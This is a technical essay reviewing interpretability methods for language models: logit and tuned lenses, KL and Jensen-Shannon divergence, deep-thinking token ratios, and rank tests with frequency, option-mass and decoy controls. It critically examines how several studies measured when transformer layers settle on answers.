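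To compare the full distributions, nostalgebraist plotted the KL divergence of each layer's readout from the final output, $D(p_L\,\|\,p_\ell)$, and included the input vector before any layer had added to it. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, so at this point the lens gives nearly all the probability to the input token. The divergence there was far above 30, the top of the plot's color scale. It fell sharply after one layer and then declined smoothly. nostalgebraist concluded that the model discards its input immediately and then works with guesses about the next token.

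Another example in the post was hard to reconcile with this. In a text that contains "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second *plasma*, but the token ranked low until the last few layers. The model could not have copied the word if it had discarded it, so the word must have been represented in some form that the plots did not show.

In the comments, Gurkenglas and algon33 suggested measuring the layers against the input instead of the output. At the start, the lens gives the input token almost all the probability, so $D(p_{\text{input}}\,\|\,p_\ell)$ is roughly the negative log probability of that token at layer $\ell$. This divergence also jumped after the first layer, but by much less, and it never reached 30. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, out of about 50,000, and the first *plasma* kept a strikingly good rank. In an addendum,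 nostalgebraist accepted that the original picture had been misleading and guessed that early layers preserve rare words so that later layers can copy them. That doesn't explain why the tokens "G" and "PT" were not well preserved on their first appearance in the passage.

Rank and KL divergence can give opposite impressions of the same state. A token ranked 1,000th has a probability of at most .001, so its divergence from a near-certain input is at least about 10 bits, which looks like a large loss. But the token ranks above 98 percent of the vocabulary.

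Much of the original jump could also happen without any information about the next word. A uniform readout over GPT-2's vocabulary has a KL of at most 15.6 bits from any final output. So KL could fall from above 30 bits to about 15 just because the first layer spread out a prediction that had put almost all its probability on the wrong token. A KL curve is easier to interpret when the graph also shows the KL of a readout that ignores the prompt.

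The post's addendum also explains why we can't read KL values as distances along a path from input to output. With a true distance, going through an intermediate point is never shorter than going directly, but with KL it can be. Suppose three readouts give one of two options probabilities of .5, .9 and .99. The KL from the first readout to the second is 0.74 bits and from the second to the third 0.21, but from the first to the third it is 2.33, more than twice the sum.

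The square root of JSD does obey this rule, and the software library SciPy labels it a metric. Using JSD could have removed the jump. If the input readout is certain of one token and the final output is certain of another, the JSD between them is 1 bit, the maximum. If the first layer's readout gives little probability to either token, its JSD from each of them is also close to 1 bit.

### A lens trained on the output

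Part of the distance between a layer's readout and the final output doesn't depend on the prompt. Belrose and colleagues measured this part in GPT-Neo-2.7B as the KL divergence between the averaged readout and the averaged final output, which was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The KL between two averages can't exceed the average of the individual KLs, so a logit-lens curve of average KL for this model must stay at 4 bits or more through most of the network, even on prompts where the right answer ranks first early on.

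Belrose and colleagues also argue that, because of this bias, successive readouts can't be treated as the updated beliefs of a rational agent. Such an agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction. Someone who knew which tokens the logit lens assigns too little probability could bet on them and make an unlimited profit on average.

The tuned lens removes most of the bias, but it is trained to minimize KL from the final output, so a lower KL is not independent evidence that it decodes the layer better. Perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average log loss in bits, is a fairer test because it depends on the actual next token in the text. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity generally fell from one layer to the next.

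The choice of lens can reverse a finding about depth. Belrose and colleagues defined a prompt's *prediction depth* as the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. They expected it to be greater for questions that Pythia 12B had learned late in training. With the tuned lens, prediction depth correlated positively with how late the questions were learned on all 11 tasks they reported, but with the logit lens the correlation was negative on two of them. On one of these tasks, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was −.34 with the logit lens and +.59 with the tuned lens.

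### Can the tuned lens find an answer too early?

On the *Mars* and *red* prompt that Gurnee and colleagues tested, the tuned lens seemed to produce the answer before the model had computed it. To see how this could happen, suppose a layer's state encodes that a question concerns France and asks for a capital, but does not yet encode *Paris*. A linear map can add one point to words connected with France and one point to capitals, so *Paris* gets two points while *London* and *baguette* get one each. The lens has then combined the two facts, and the KL from the output falls at a layer where the model has not yet combined them.

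Belrose and colleagues defend the lens partly by pointing out that it is trained to match the model's own output instead of the correct answers, which protects against crediting the model with knowledge it never had. But an early layer can still get credit for something a later layer computes, because that output includes the work of every layer. The problem is limited because the lens is only a matrix and a constant, which can't carry out long computations, but the France example needs only addition.

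They also tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. They searched a layer's state for the direction whose removal most changed the lens's readout, measured by KL, then repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found. To remove a direction, they set the state's value along it to its average over the data. They then removed the same directions while the model ran and measured the change in its final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of .89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens's readout but a small effect on the model's output.

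A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the ten most important directions with values from another text, one position at a time, and checked whether the readout and the final output changed in similar ways. The changes were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These experiments are good evidence that the tuned lens doesn't depend on features the model ignores. They can't show whether the lens reports answers before the model has retrieved them, because the model also uses the information it needs to retrieve an answer. Removing "France" from the state would lower the probability of *Paris* in both the readout and the final output, whether or not the layer had already retrieved *Paris*.

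### When the answer leads but KL stays high

The opposite error is also common, especially with the logit lens. Let $p$ be the answer's final probability and $a$ its probability at the layer. Let $r_L$ and $r_\ell$ be the final and layer distributions over all the other tokens, rescaled to add up to one. The KL divergence then splits exactly into

$$D(p_L\,\|\,p_\ell)=\underbrace{p\log_2\frac{p}{a}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-a}}_{\text{the answer's probability}}+\underbrace{(1-p)\,D(r_L\,\|\,r_\ell)}_{\text{the other tokens}}$$

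In the five-token example, the final output gives *Paris* .60, *London* .30, and the three function words .04, .03 and .03. A layer could also give *Paris* .60 but give *London* .01 and the function words .20, .10 and .09. The first part of the KL would then be zero, because *Paris* has exactly its final probability, but the other tokens would bring the KL to 1.28 bits. That is higher than the 0.83 bits at layer 2 of the original example, even though *Paris* has a clear lead here and led by only one percentage point there.

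A difference in scale instead affects the answer's part. In the equal-score example with 50,000 tokens, a lead of 14 logits in the final output gives the answer a probability of .96. If the lens halves every logit, the probability falls to .02 and the KL is 5.1 bits, although no token has changed rank. The tuned lens's matrix can learn to correct the scale, which the logit lens cannot do.

The order of the two distributions matters more as the final output becomes more certain. Suppose the output gives the answer .999, a layer gives it .29, and both divide the remainder among the other tokens in the same proportions. The KL divergence is 1.8 bits with the final output first and 6.2 bits with the layer first. The second figure is larger because the layer gives .71 to tokens that together get only .001 from the output. Putting the final output first suits a claim about stopping early, because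 it measures the regret of using the layer in place of the output.

### JSD and "deep-thinking tokens"

JSD avoids the choice of order by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $m=\frac12(p_L+p_\ell)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_L,p_\ell)=\tfrac12D(p_L\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12D(p_\ell\,\|\,m)$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from zero to $\log 2$, which is 1 bit with base-2 logarithms or about 0.693 nats with natural ones. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) notes this range and uses the divergence to measure how far a model's predictions deviate from a reference.

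Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use JSD to estimate how much work a model does on each token. They apply the logit lens at every layer as the model generates text, and count a token as settled at the first layer where the JSD from the final output is .5 or less. A token that settles at least 85 percent of the way through the network, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model, is a *deep-thinking token*. The *deep-thinking ratio* of a response is the share of its tokens that are deep-thinking tokens.

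When the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B answered a scientific question, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early. Tokens after "+" or "=" settled late, as did the answers. The answer "13" settled earlier when the model repeated it.

Chen and colleagues intended a strict definition of settling, so they replaced each layer's JSD with the lowest value reached so far. This doesn't change which layer is chosen, because the lowest value so far first drops below .5 at the same layer as the JSD. If the JSDs at six layers are .9, .4, .8, .7, .3 and 0, both methods choose layer 2, even though the readout moves away from the final output at layer 3. A rule that required the JSD to stay below .5 would choose layer 5.

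### What a cut-off of .5 means

If the final output is almost certain of one answer, the JSD depends only on the probability $a$ that the layer gives that answer. In bits, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}=1+\tfrac12\bigl[a\log_2a-(1+a)\log_2(1+a)\bigr]$$

A JSD of .5 bits corresponds to a probability of about .29, whatever the answer's rank. The answer ranks first by a wide margin if the remaining .71 is spread over hundreds of tokens, but second if it all belongs to one wrong token. The layer passes the .5-bit threshold in both cases, even though the wrong token in the second case has more than twice the answer's probability.

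The same cut-off value means different things in different units. For each cut-off, the table gives the minimum probability that a layer must assign to an answer that has probability 1 in the final output.

| Cut-off | JSD in bits | JSD in nats | Square root of JSD in nats | KL in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .25 | .58 | .44 | .83 | .84 |
| .50 | .29 | .12 | .44 | .71 |
| .75 | .10 | any | .07 | .59 |

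Chen and colleagues do not specify the base of the logarithm in their formula, but their results imply that they measured the JSD in bits. They tried cut-offs of .25, .5 and .75, and the ratio correlated positively with accuracy at all three. In nats, the JSD cannot exceed .693, so with a cut-off of .75 every token would settle at layer 1. Every response would then have a ratio of zero, and the ratio could not correlate with accuracy. The square root of the JSD can reach .83 in nats, which is above .75, but their formula does not take the square root.

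When the final output is less certain, the cut-off is even easier to pass. In the five-token example, the JSDs for layers 1 to 3 are .46, .22 and .41 bits, so all three layers pass. The token would count as settled at layer 1, where *Paris* ranks fourth, even though layer 3 gives *London* a probability of 96 percent. In contrast, the change of scale from 14 logits to 7 gives a JSD of .80 bits, so the layer fails even though every token already has its final rank.

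### The deep-thinking ratio and accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested eight variants of reasoning models on three sets of competition mathematics questions and one of graduate-level science questions, sampling 25 responses per question. For each of the 32 combinations of model and question set, they sorted the responses into five equal groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. They did the same for several simpler measures based on the final output or the length of the response.

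| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | .687 |
| Self-certainty (KL of the final output from a uniform distribution) | .605 |
| Shortness (number of tokens, negated) | .594 |
| Negative entropy | .571 |
| Log probability | .527 |
| Negative perplexity | .219 |

The ratio had the highest average correlation, but only by a small margin. Self-certainty and shortness each had a higher correlation than the ratio in 12 of the 32 combinations. For the smaller GPT-OSS model at its medium reasoning setting, the ratio's correlations on the 2024 and 2025 sets of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) were −.19 and .16, compared with .83 and .76 for shortness. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on the 2024 set, the ratio's correlation was −.66.

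Grouping the responses also makes the relationship look stronger than it is for individual responses. If the five groups had accuracies of 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 percent and evenly spaced ratios, the correlation across groups would be 1, but the correlation across individual responses would be about .03. Knowing a response's group would hardly help predict whether it was correct. With only five points, a correlation at least as strong as .687 in either direction would also arise by chance about one time in five if the two quantities were unrelated. Averages over 30 random seeds and 32 combinations are more trustworthy than any single entry, though the combinations share questions and models.

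Length could explain some of the result. Chen and colleagues give an example of a wrong response of 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9 percent and a correct one of 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0 percent. The wrong response contained more than five times as many deep-thinking tokens (about 3,850 compared with 710), and its ratio was lower only because it was so much longer. The correlations are calculated for one measure at a time, so they don't show how much information the ratio adds when the length is already known.

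A selection experiment gives better evidence that the ratio is useful. For each question, Chen and colleagues generated 48 responses, calculated the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each, and took a majority vote among the half with the highest ratios. With GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME set, this vote was right 94.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.7 percent for a vote among all 48, and it took about half as much computation. The gain is less than one question out of 30. Selecting half the responses by self-certainty took about the same computation, and the ratio did better in seven of eight comparisons across two models. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this advantage, because the method only compares responses to the same question.

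Within one setting, a high ratio goes with better answers, but the ratio isn't a general measure of thinking. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning level of GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy went up and the ratio went down. They suggest that the model shifts its computation from deep revision of each token to a longer chain of tokens, and they warn against comparing ratios across models or settings.

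### Other distances and other models

Chen and colleagues also replaced JSD with two other distances, keeping the cut-off at 0.5. One was KL divergence with the final output as the first argument. The other was one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's vector and the final vector, which doesn't require a lens. They tested GPT-OSS-120B at its medium setting on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME 2025 and one from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

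| Distance | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| JSD | .869 | .895 |
| KL | −.698 | .409 |
| Cosine | .633 | .172 |

They take this as support for JSD, but the comparison changes both the distance and the strictness of the test. When the final output puts all its probability on one answer, a layer passes a JSD cut-off of .5 bits by giving that answer a probability of .29, but needs .71 to pass a KL cut-off of .5 bits. A KL cut-off would have to be about 1.8 bits to be equally strict. The table is good evidence that a cut-off of .5 doesn't transfer from one distance to another, but weak evidence that JSD is the better distance.

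Their explanation for the poor KL result is also doubtful. They suggest that KL could be artificially small because early readouts are nearly flat and give probability to many tokens with almost no probability in the final output. But when the final output is the first argument of KL, a flat readout has a large KL from a confident output, up to 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000. The KL is small only if the output is also nearly flat.

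On the science questions, with the smaller GPT-OSS model at its high reasoning setting, a cut-off of .25 gave a flatter relationship between the proportion of deep-thinking tokens and accuracy than .5 or .75. Moving the depth fraction between .8 and .95 changed the proportions, but the relationship stayed positive. By Chen and colleagues' definition, a lower depth fraction includes more layers, so it can only raise the number of deep-thinking tokens, although they describe it as stricter.

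In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) applied the same cut-off and depth fraction to three smaller reasoning models. Between 46 and 76 percent of tokens counted as deep. The most common deep tokens were spaces, punctuation and function words like "the", whereas Chen and colleagues had found that function words often settle early.

Yauw and colleagues used different models, but they also changed the measurement in ways that could matter. They required the JSD to stay below .5 at every later layer, which can only make tokens settle later. They applied the model's final normalization before decoding each layer, a step that Chen and colleagues' formula leaves out. They calculated JSD with SciPy, whose function returns the square root of the JSD and uses natural logarithms by default. If they used its output directly, a layer had to assign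 a probability of about .44, instead of .29, to an answer the final layer was certain of in order to pass.

Yauw and colleagues acknowledge that typical distances differ between models, so the shares of deep tokens aren't comparable across models even with a fixed cut-off. To separate the effects of the model from those of the measurement, one would have to apply both definitions to the same responses, with the same normalization and units.

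## Rank tests with controls for common words and answer options

A lens can rank a function word such as *the* first at an early layer on almost any prompt, so when *the* is the right answer, an early first place is weak evidence that the model has computed the answer. Similarly, the letters A to D can rise in rank in a multiple-choice test as soon as the model detects the format. An early rank is evidence of knowledge only if it is better than the rank the answer would get just for being a common word or an answer option.

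### Common words in the first layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly word frequency affects which token ranks first. They cut passages from English Wikipedia at random points, had four models predict the next token, and recorded the tuned lens's top-ranked token at each layer. They then grouped these tokens by how often each occurs in Wikipedia, where the ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

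In Pythia-6.9B, one of those ten tokens ranked first at layer 1 on more than 75 percent of the passages, but the ten made up only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80 percent of these early top-ranked tokens. When a token outside the hundred most frequent ranked first at layer 1, later layers replaced it almost every time. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model begins with guesses based on word frequency and refines them as it processes the context.

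By these figures, about 75 of every 100 passages have a top-ten token in first place at layer 1, and about 15 of those still have the same token there at the end. About 33 passages end with a top-ten token, so nearly half of those final choices already ranked first at layer 1. For final choices outside the hundred most frequent tokens, the proportion is close to zero. A researcher who looked only at the rank of the final choice would conclude that the model knows many common words after one layer and almost no rare ones.

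### Whether the guess comes from the model or the lens

The logit lens gives the opposite pattern. At early layers, its top-ranked token is usually outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode those layers. That group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a garbled readout will usually rank one of them first.

They also checked whether the tuned lens creates the preference for common words. For each token, they compared its average probability at a layer with its average in the final output. The tuned lens matched the final averages, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers. But this match is weak evidence that the tuned lens doesn't create the preference, because training pushes the lens toward matching. If a layer's state had no information about the next token, the lens with the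 lowest KL divergence would output the average final distribution on every prompt. The averages would then match perfectly, even though the same common word would always rank first.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that the lens isn't the source of the common words. They trained the lens for each layer in the same way, so they expect a biased lens to favor common words at every layer, but common words dominate only the early layers. The lens could still be the source, because a lens trained to match the model's output needs to rely on word frequency only where the layer's state is uninformative.

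In their most direct check, they retrained the lens with the influence of *the* on the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, to that of a much rarer word. *The* was still the second most common top token in the early layers. However, a lens can learn to favor *the* without training on it. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that several families of models, including Pythia, have a single direction in the output matrix that encodes how often each token appears in ordinary text. Shifting a state along that direction raises the scores of common tokens together, so a lens that learned to favor *of*, *and* and the comma would probably favor *the* as well.

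The checks therefore don't settle whether the early layers contain a guess or the lens supplies one. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's early advantage comes almost entirely from its constant, which suggests that the lens supplies much of the guess. In either case, a common word ranking first in an early layer is poor evidence that the model knows the answer.

### A baseline for word frequency

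Word frequency also affects ranks at the end of the network. Liu, Arora and colleagues split the final state into a part along the frequency direction and a remainder that depends on the context. The output probability of token $v$ is then approximately

$$p(v)\propto f(v)^{\lambda}\,C(v)$$

where $f(v)$ is the token's frequency, $C(v)$ is the support it gets from the context, and $\lambda$ is the weight on frequency. The weight was high at the start of a passage and fell as the text went on. It jumped when they spliced in an unrelated article, and stayed high when they shuffled the tokens.

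In one arithmetic problem, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had to divide cookies among four friends and their host. The token *invited*, which would have led the model to count the host, had a probability of 16 percent but ranked below the comma and the word *and*. Reducing $\lambda$ to 65 percent of its value moved *invited* to first place, and the model got the right answer. The context already supported *invited*, but more frequent tokens outranked it. The experiment changed only the final state, so it doesn't show how large the effect is at earlier layers.

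Usable information for a single prompt suggests a control for frequency. The baseline here is the answer's average probability at the same layer over unrelated prompts, $\bar p_\ell(y)$:

$$\log_2 p_\ell(y\mid x)-\log_2 \bar p_\ell(y)$$

If a model gives *Warsaw* a probability of .0001 on a question about Poland and .0000001 on average, its log probability is about 10 bits higher on the question, although *Warsaw* may still rank in the hundreds. The equivalent control for rank is the fraction of unrelated prompts on which the answer ranks at least as high as it does on the question.

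### First and last crossings

Gupta and colleagues also compared parts of speech by recording the first layer at which the model's final choice reached a given rank. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as *the* first reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so around layer 20. They interpret this as evidence that models use less depth for easier words. But determiners are also the most likely words to rank first at an early layer regardless of the prompt.

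A *last-crossing layer* is the layer from which a token stays within the chosen rank through the final layer. For rank 1, this is Belrose and colleagues' prediction depth, which *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) calls the settling layer. Gupta and colleagues found similar differences between parts of speech with first and last crossings. This makes it unlikely that the result comes from tokens briefly reaching the rank in early layers, but the lens could still be ranking a common word first by default, whatever the prompt. Suppose a lens ranks *the* first on every prompt through layer 20 and the final choice first from layer 21. The first and last crossings are then both at layer 1 when the final choice is *the*, and both at layer 21 when it is any other word. The default is visible only on the prompts where *the* ranks first and is later replaced.

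Suppose four options are in a random, independent order at each of 24 layers, and the final order appears at layer 25. On average, the final top option first reaches first place at layer 4, but its last crossing is at layer 24.7, much closer to where the final order forms. Neighboring layers in a real network resemble each other, so the gap between the two measures would usually be smaller.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports tuned-lens results for a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens of text. The correct next token ranked first at one or more layers in 47 percent of cases, but at the last layer in only 39 percent. The model's final prediction was therefore wrong in at least a sixth of the cases where the correct token had ranked first at some layer. By the tenth layer, the correct token had already ranked first at least once in 40 percent of cases, more than the model finally gets right, although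 it ranked first at the tenth layer itself in only 35 percent.

### Facts the model answered correctly

On factual questions, Gupta and colleagues measured the layer at which each token of the answer first ranked top. In Pythia-6.9B, this was around layer 15 for one-token answers and around layer 25 for the first token of longer answers. In three-token answers such as "New York City", the first, second and third tokens first ranked top at about layers 27, 20 and 12.

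The later tokens need their own baseline, because *York* is likely to follow *New* whatever the question. Their early crossings may reflect common phrases more than recall of the fact. The results for different token positions also come from largely different prompts. For two-token answers, Pythia's results cover 353 prompts for the first token and 2,085 for the second.

Gupta and colleagues included only correct answers in the main analysis because it is hard to tell where a wrong answer ends. Given "The capital of USA is", a model might continue with "New York and it is awesome", or with "the best city in the world", which doesn't try to name the capital. In a separate analysis, they had Gemini 2.5 pick out the wrong answers that did state a fact and mark where each one ended. Later tokens again tended to appear in earlier layers than first tokens, but multi-token answers did not take more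 layers than one-token answers. The finding that longer answers need more layers therefore holds only for facts the model got right. An analysis limited to correct answers also can't show whether an answer that ranks first in an early layer is more likely to be correct, because it has no wrong answers for comparison.

### Letters that rise before the choice

In multiple-choice tests, an answer may rank high only because it is the right type of answer. Gupta and colleagues gave their models four solved examples followed by a new question, and used the tuned lens to track the average rank of each permitted answer. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the letters A, B, C and D reached the top ranks within the first half of the network. The leading letter then kept changing through the later layers, with some preference for A in the middle layers. When the models judged whether film reviews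 were favorable, *positive* and *negative* also rose early, and *positive* led on average until the last layer.

They tested this account by patching. At a given layer, they took the state at the answer position from a run on a film review and copied it into a run on an MMLU question. When they patched early layers, Pythia still answered with a letter. Past a certain depth, it answered *positive* or *negative*, although neither was an option in the question. The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers above every other token. The two depths also matched in GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B, where *neutral* or a lowercase letter sometimes held one of the top places and delayed the lens's estimate.

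The experiment is good evidence that the state specifies the type of answer from that depth onward. It doesn't show that the model chooses between the answers afterward, because Gupta and colleagues counted only whether the output was a film-review label, not whether it was the label for that particular review.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested the choice itself by patching hidden states between two versions of the same question with the options in a different order. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, on questions whose answer the model could copy from the prompt, the state at layer 24 determined which letter it would choose. The chosen letter's logit-lens score rose most at layers 26 and 29, so in this model the choice came before the letters were easy to read. The two studies used different models and lenses, so they don't establish a single order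 for the two steps.

The clearest evidence that letters can rank high because of the format comes from prompts that labeled the options Q, Z, R and X. In earlier layers, Olmo and a small Qwen model gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, although none of these was a permitted answer. They switched abruptly to Q, Z, R and X at layers 29 and 23, respectively. When the options were labeled 1 to 4, the probability of A to D stayed negligible.

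A full-vocabulary rank of 4 may therefore mean only that the model predicts one of the answer letters. When the four letters fill the top four places, the right one is always in the top five, even if their order is random. A researcher who compares this result with the chance level for the full vocabulary will mistake it for knowledge of the answer.

### Separating the format from the answer

The answer's probability splits into the total probability of the permitted options and the answer's share of that total. Writing $M_\ell$ for the total, or *option mass*, and $s_\ell(y)$ for the share,

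$$\log_2 p_\ell(y)=\log_2 M_\ell+\log_2 s_\ell(y)$$

An invented example with four options shows how the two parts can change at different layers.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option mass | .001 | .90 | .90 |
| Correct option's share | .25 | .25 | .90 |
| Correct option's probability | .00025 | .225 | .81 |
| Log probability (bits) | −11.97 | −2.15 | −0.30 |

The log probability rises by 9.8 bits between layers 10 and 20, while the share stays at chance. Only the later rise of 1.8 bits reflects a preference for the right option.

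Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, measured option mass, the total probability of the answer options, at every layer. The models read short family stories and completed sentences such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", where the answer was one of 14 relation words. Under the logit lens, option mass was very high from about two-thirds of the way through each network. In almost all the models, it then dipped in the last layers.

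In several larger models, the right word ranked first a few layers earlier when the story required fewer steps of reasoning. Curth and colleagues take this as evidence that these models need less depth for easier problems. But the option mass also rose earlier on easier stories, so part of the difference may come from the models predicting earlier that a relation word should follow. Curth and colleagues also plot when the right word first leads the other 13 options, which can help separate the two effects.

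### Ranking the options alone

*The Hard Decision Layer* applies the logit lens and ranks only the four option labels. In each model, it looks for the layer where the average rank of the model's final choice improves most. The table gives the results for 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
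| Qwen | 25 of 36 | .26 | .87 | .86 |
| Llama | 18 of 32 | .24 | .63 | .80 |
| Granite | 32 of 40 | .30 | .56 | .72 |
| Mistral | 20 of 32 | .45 | .68 | .76 |

The decision layer was nearly the same on all four question sets, and it did not change when the researchers used three or five options. Format recognition does not easily explain the jump in Qwen, because all four letters share the format and ordering them at random would give an accuracy of .25.

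Some of the study's results before the decision layer are well above chance, although it describes accuracy there as close to chance. With 100 questions, random guessing would rarely score above .34, and Mistral scored .45. On another question set, Llama scored .28 before the decision layer with letters as labels and .43 with the numerals 1 to 4. Using numerals may have made information in earlier layers readable, or the lens may have been biased toward a numeral that happened to be right more often.

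The study also suggests that a system could drop the layers after the decision layer and keep competitive accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But Llama's accuracy rose another 17 points after that layer, and a model cut off at layer 18 would choose from the whole vocabulary unless the system restricted it to the option labels.

### When the options have almost no probability

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Scoring the Wrong Question* that the options' shares can be very misleading when the option mass is tiny. They quoted a multiple-choice question to a model and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as a reply. In one example, Qwen3-4B began by answering the quoted question, giving the letter A a probability of almost exactly 1 and the five permitted numbers a total of about $5\times10^{-12}$. Rescaling the five numbers'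 probabilities to add up to 1 still produces what looks like a normal forecast.

Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts ranked a reader who was right above one who was wrong an average of 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. When Guo and colleagues supplied the opening words of a reply, the total probability of the answer options rose above one half on most questions, and the average ranking accuracy increased to 62 percent.

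The shares can be informative even when the option mass is tiny. When the same models judged whether their own answers to trivia questions were true, *True* and *False* together typically had a probability of at most $5\times10^{-8}$, but the share given to *True* still ranked correct answers above wrong ones 86 percent of the time. Option mass only measures how likely the model is to give one of the options, so checking whether their order is informative requires comparing it with the right answers.

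Guo and colleagues recommend checking that the option mass is above one half in the final output. Applying that rule to each layer would exclude most early layers from a layer study, so plotting the option mass beside the option-only accuracy makes more sense. Guo and colleagues also warn that some options begin with the same token, and the first token can't distinguish those options however much probability it has.

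### Position as a source of accuracy

Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, found a case where both the option mass and the order of the options changed. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, school science questions with two to five options. They added "Let me think step by step." to the prompt but scored the option letters before the model could write any reasoning. Accuracy among the options fell from 80.76 to 45.48 percent.

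On the questions with images, the option mass fell by a factor of 14, to $1.5\times10^{-9}$, and the correct letter's mean rank in the full vocabulary went from 5,251 to 26,562. Much of this change is expected, because after a promise to reason, the next word should be something like "First". More surprisingly, the model chose the right option on 83 percent of these questions under the original prompt, even though the correct letter's mean rank was in the thousands and the option mass was only about $2\times10^{-8}$. A full-vocabulary rank test would have missed most of the questions the model could answer, while the option-only score did not show that the letters were so improbable.

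Rescaling the options couldn't reverse the effect of the added sentence, because the sentence also changed their ranking. With it, the model chose the first option, A, on 94 percent of questions, and almost as often after Li and colleagues shuffled the contents of the options. More than half of the questions had only two options, so always choosing A would be right 40 percent of the time on the shuffled versions. The model's accuracy on them was 45.8 percent, well above the 25 percent expected by chance with four options but only 5.8 points above this baseline.

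Shuffling the contents of the options can't show whether a model prefers the letter A or the first position, since A always comes first. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D, but this method could not show whether they avoided the letter or the last position. Separating the two requires changing the labels independently of the order. For a fair accuracy score alone, averaging over all four positions is enough, because a model that always chooses the same letter then scores exactly 25 percent.

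Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the model's final state after the added sentence. It picked the right option on 78.94 percent of questions, so the state still contained most of the answers that were missed when using the letters' scores. To check that the classifier wasn't just learning which letters are usually correct, they shuffled the states between questions in a smaller test. Its accuracy fell from 86 to 34 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from random choice. When they trained a classifier at each layer, accuracy stayed near chance through the middle of the network and rose sharply in the late layers, both with and without the added sentence.

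## Rank tests with decoy answers and cut-offs

An open question such as "Where was Ada Lovelace born?" doesn't come with wrong answers, as a multiple-choice question does. Researchers therefore supply *decoys*, which are wrong answers of the same type, and score them in the same way as the right one. This shows whether a layer scores the right city above other cities or just scores cities in general highly. Many researchers also set a cut-off and count an answer as present if it ranks in, say, the top 10 or the top 100. Both methods have produced evidence that models represent answers they don't give, but the size of the effect depends on the layers, decoys and cut-off the researcher chooses.

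### Searching many layers

Suppose a test at a single layer has a false-hit rate of 5 percent, so that on one prompt in twenty it finds an answer that the layer doesn't contain. If a researcher applies the test to twenty independent layers and counts a hit at any of them, the chance of at least one false hit is

$$1-.95^{20}\approx .64$$

Taking the highest score over the layers has the same effect, because the highest score passes a cut-off whenever any of the scores does.

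Real layers aren't independent, because a misreading at one tends to recur at the next. If all twenty readouts always agreed, the false-hit rate would stay at 5 percent. The true rate is probably between 5 and 64 percent, depending on how similar the layers are. Lowering the false-hit rate at each layer to 0.26 percent would bring the total back to 5 percent for independent layers, but for similar layers this would be too strict and miss real answers.

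Decoys make this correction unnecessary. If a researcher takes the highest score over the same layers for the right answer and for each of eight decoys, all nine candidates get the same number of chances. If the layers contain no information about the question and the lens has no general bias toward right answers over decoys, each candidate has a one in nine (11 percent) chance of scoring highest, however many layers the researcher searches and however similar they are.

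### Readable answers on PopQA

Ruscio and Thompson used this design in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They asked eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 questions each from PopQA, a set of factual questions on topics such as where people were born and who wrote particular books. They counted a question as a failure if any other token containing a letter or digit had a higher final score than the first token of the right answer. Each model failed on 358 to 426 of the 500 questions.

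For each failure, they recorded the answer's highest log probability between 40 and 90 percent of the way through the network. They then did the same for up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of answers to other questions of the same kind. With $s_\ell(v)$ as the score of token $v$ at layer $\ell$, the answer $a$ is *readable* if

$$\max_\ell s_\ell(a)>\max_d\max_\ell s_\ell(d)$$

where $d$ runs over the decoys. An answer that passes this test outscores every decoy at the layer where its own score is highest, since no decoy's score there can exceed that decoy's maximum. But an answer can lead at nine layers out of ten and still fail because one decoy scored higher at the tenth. Log probabilities usually rise as readouts become more concentrated, so the layers with the most concentrated readouts probably decide many of the comparisons.

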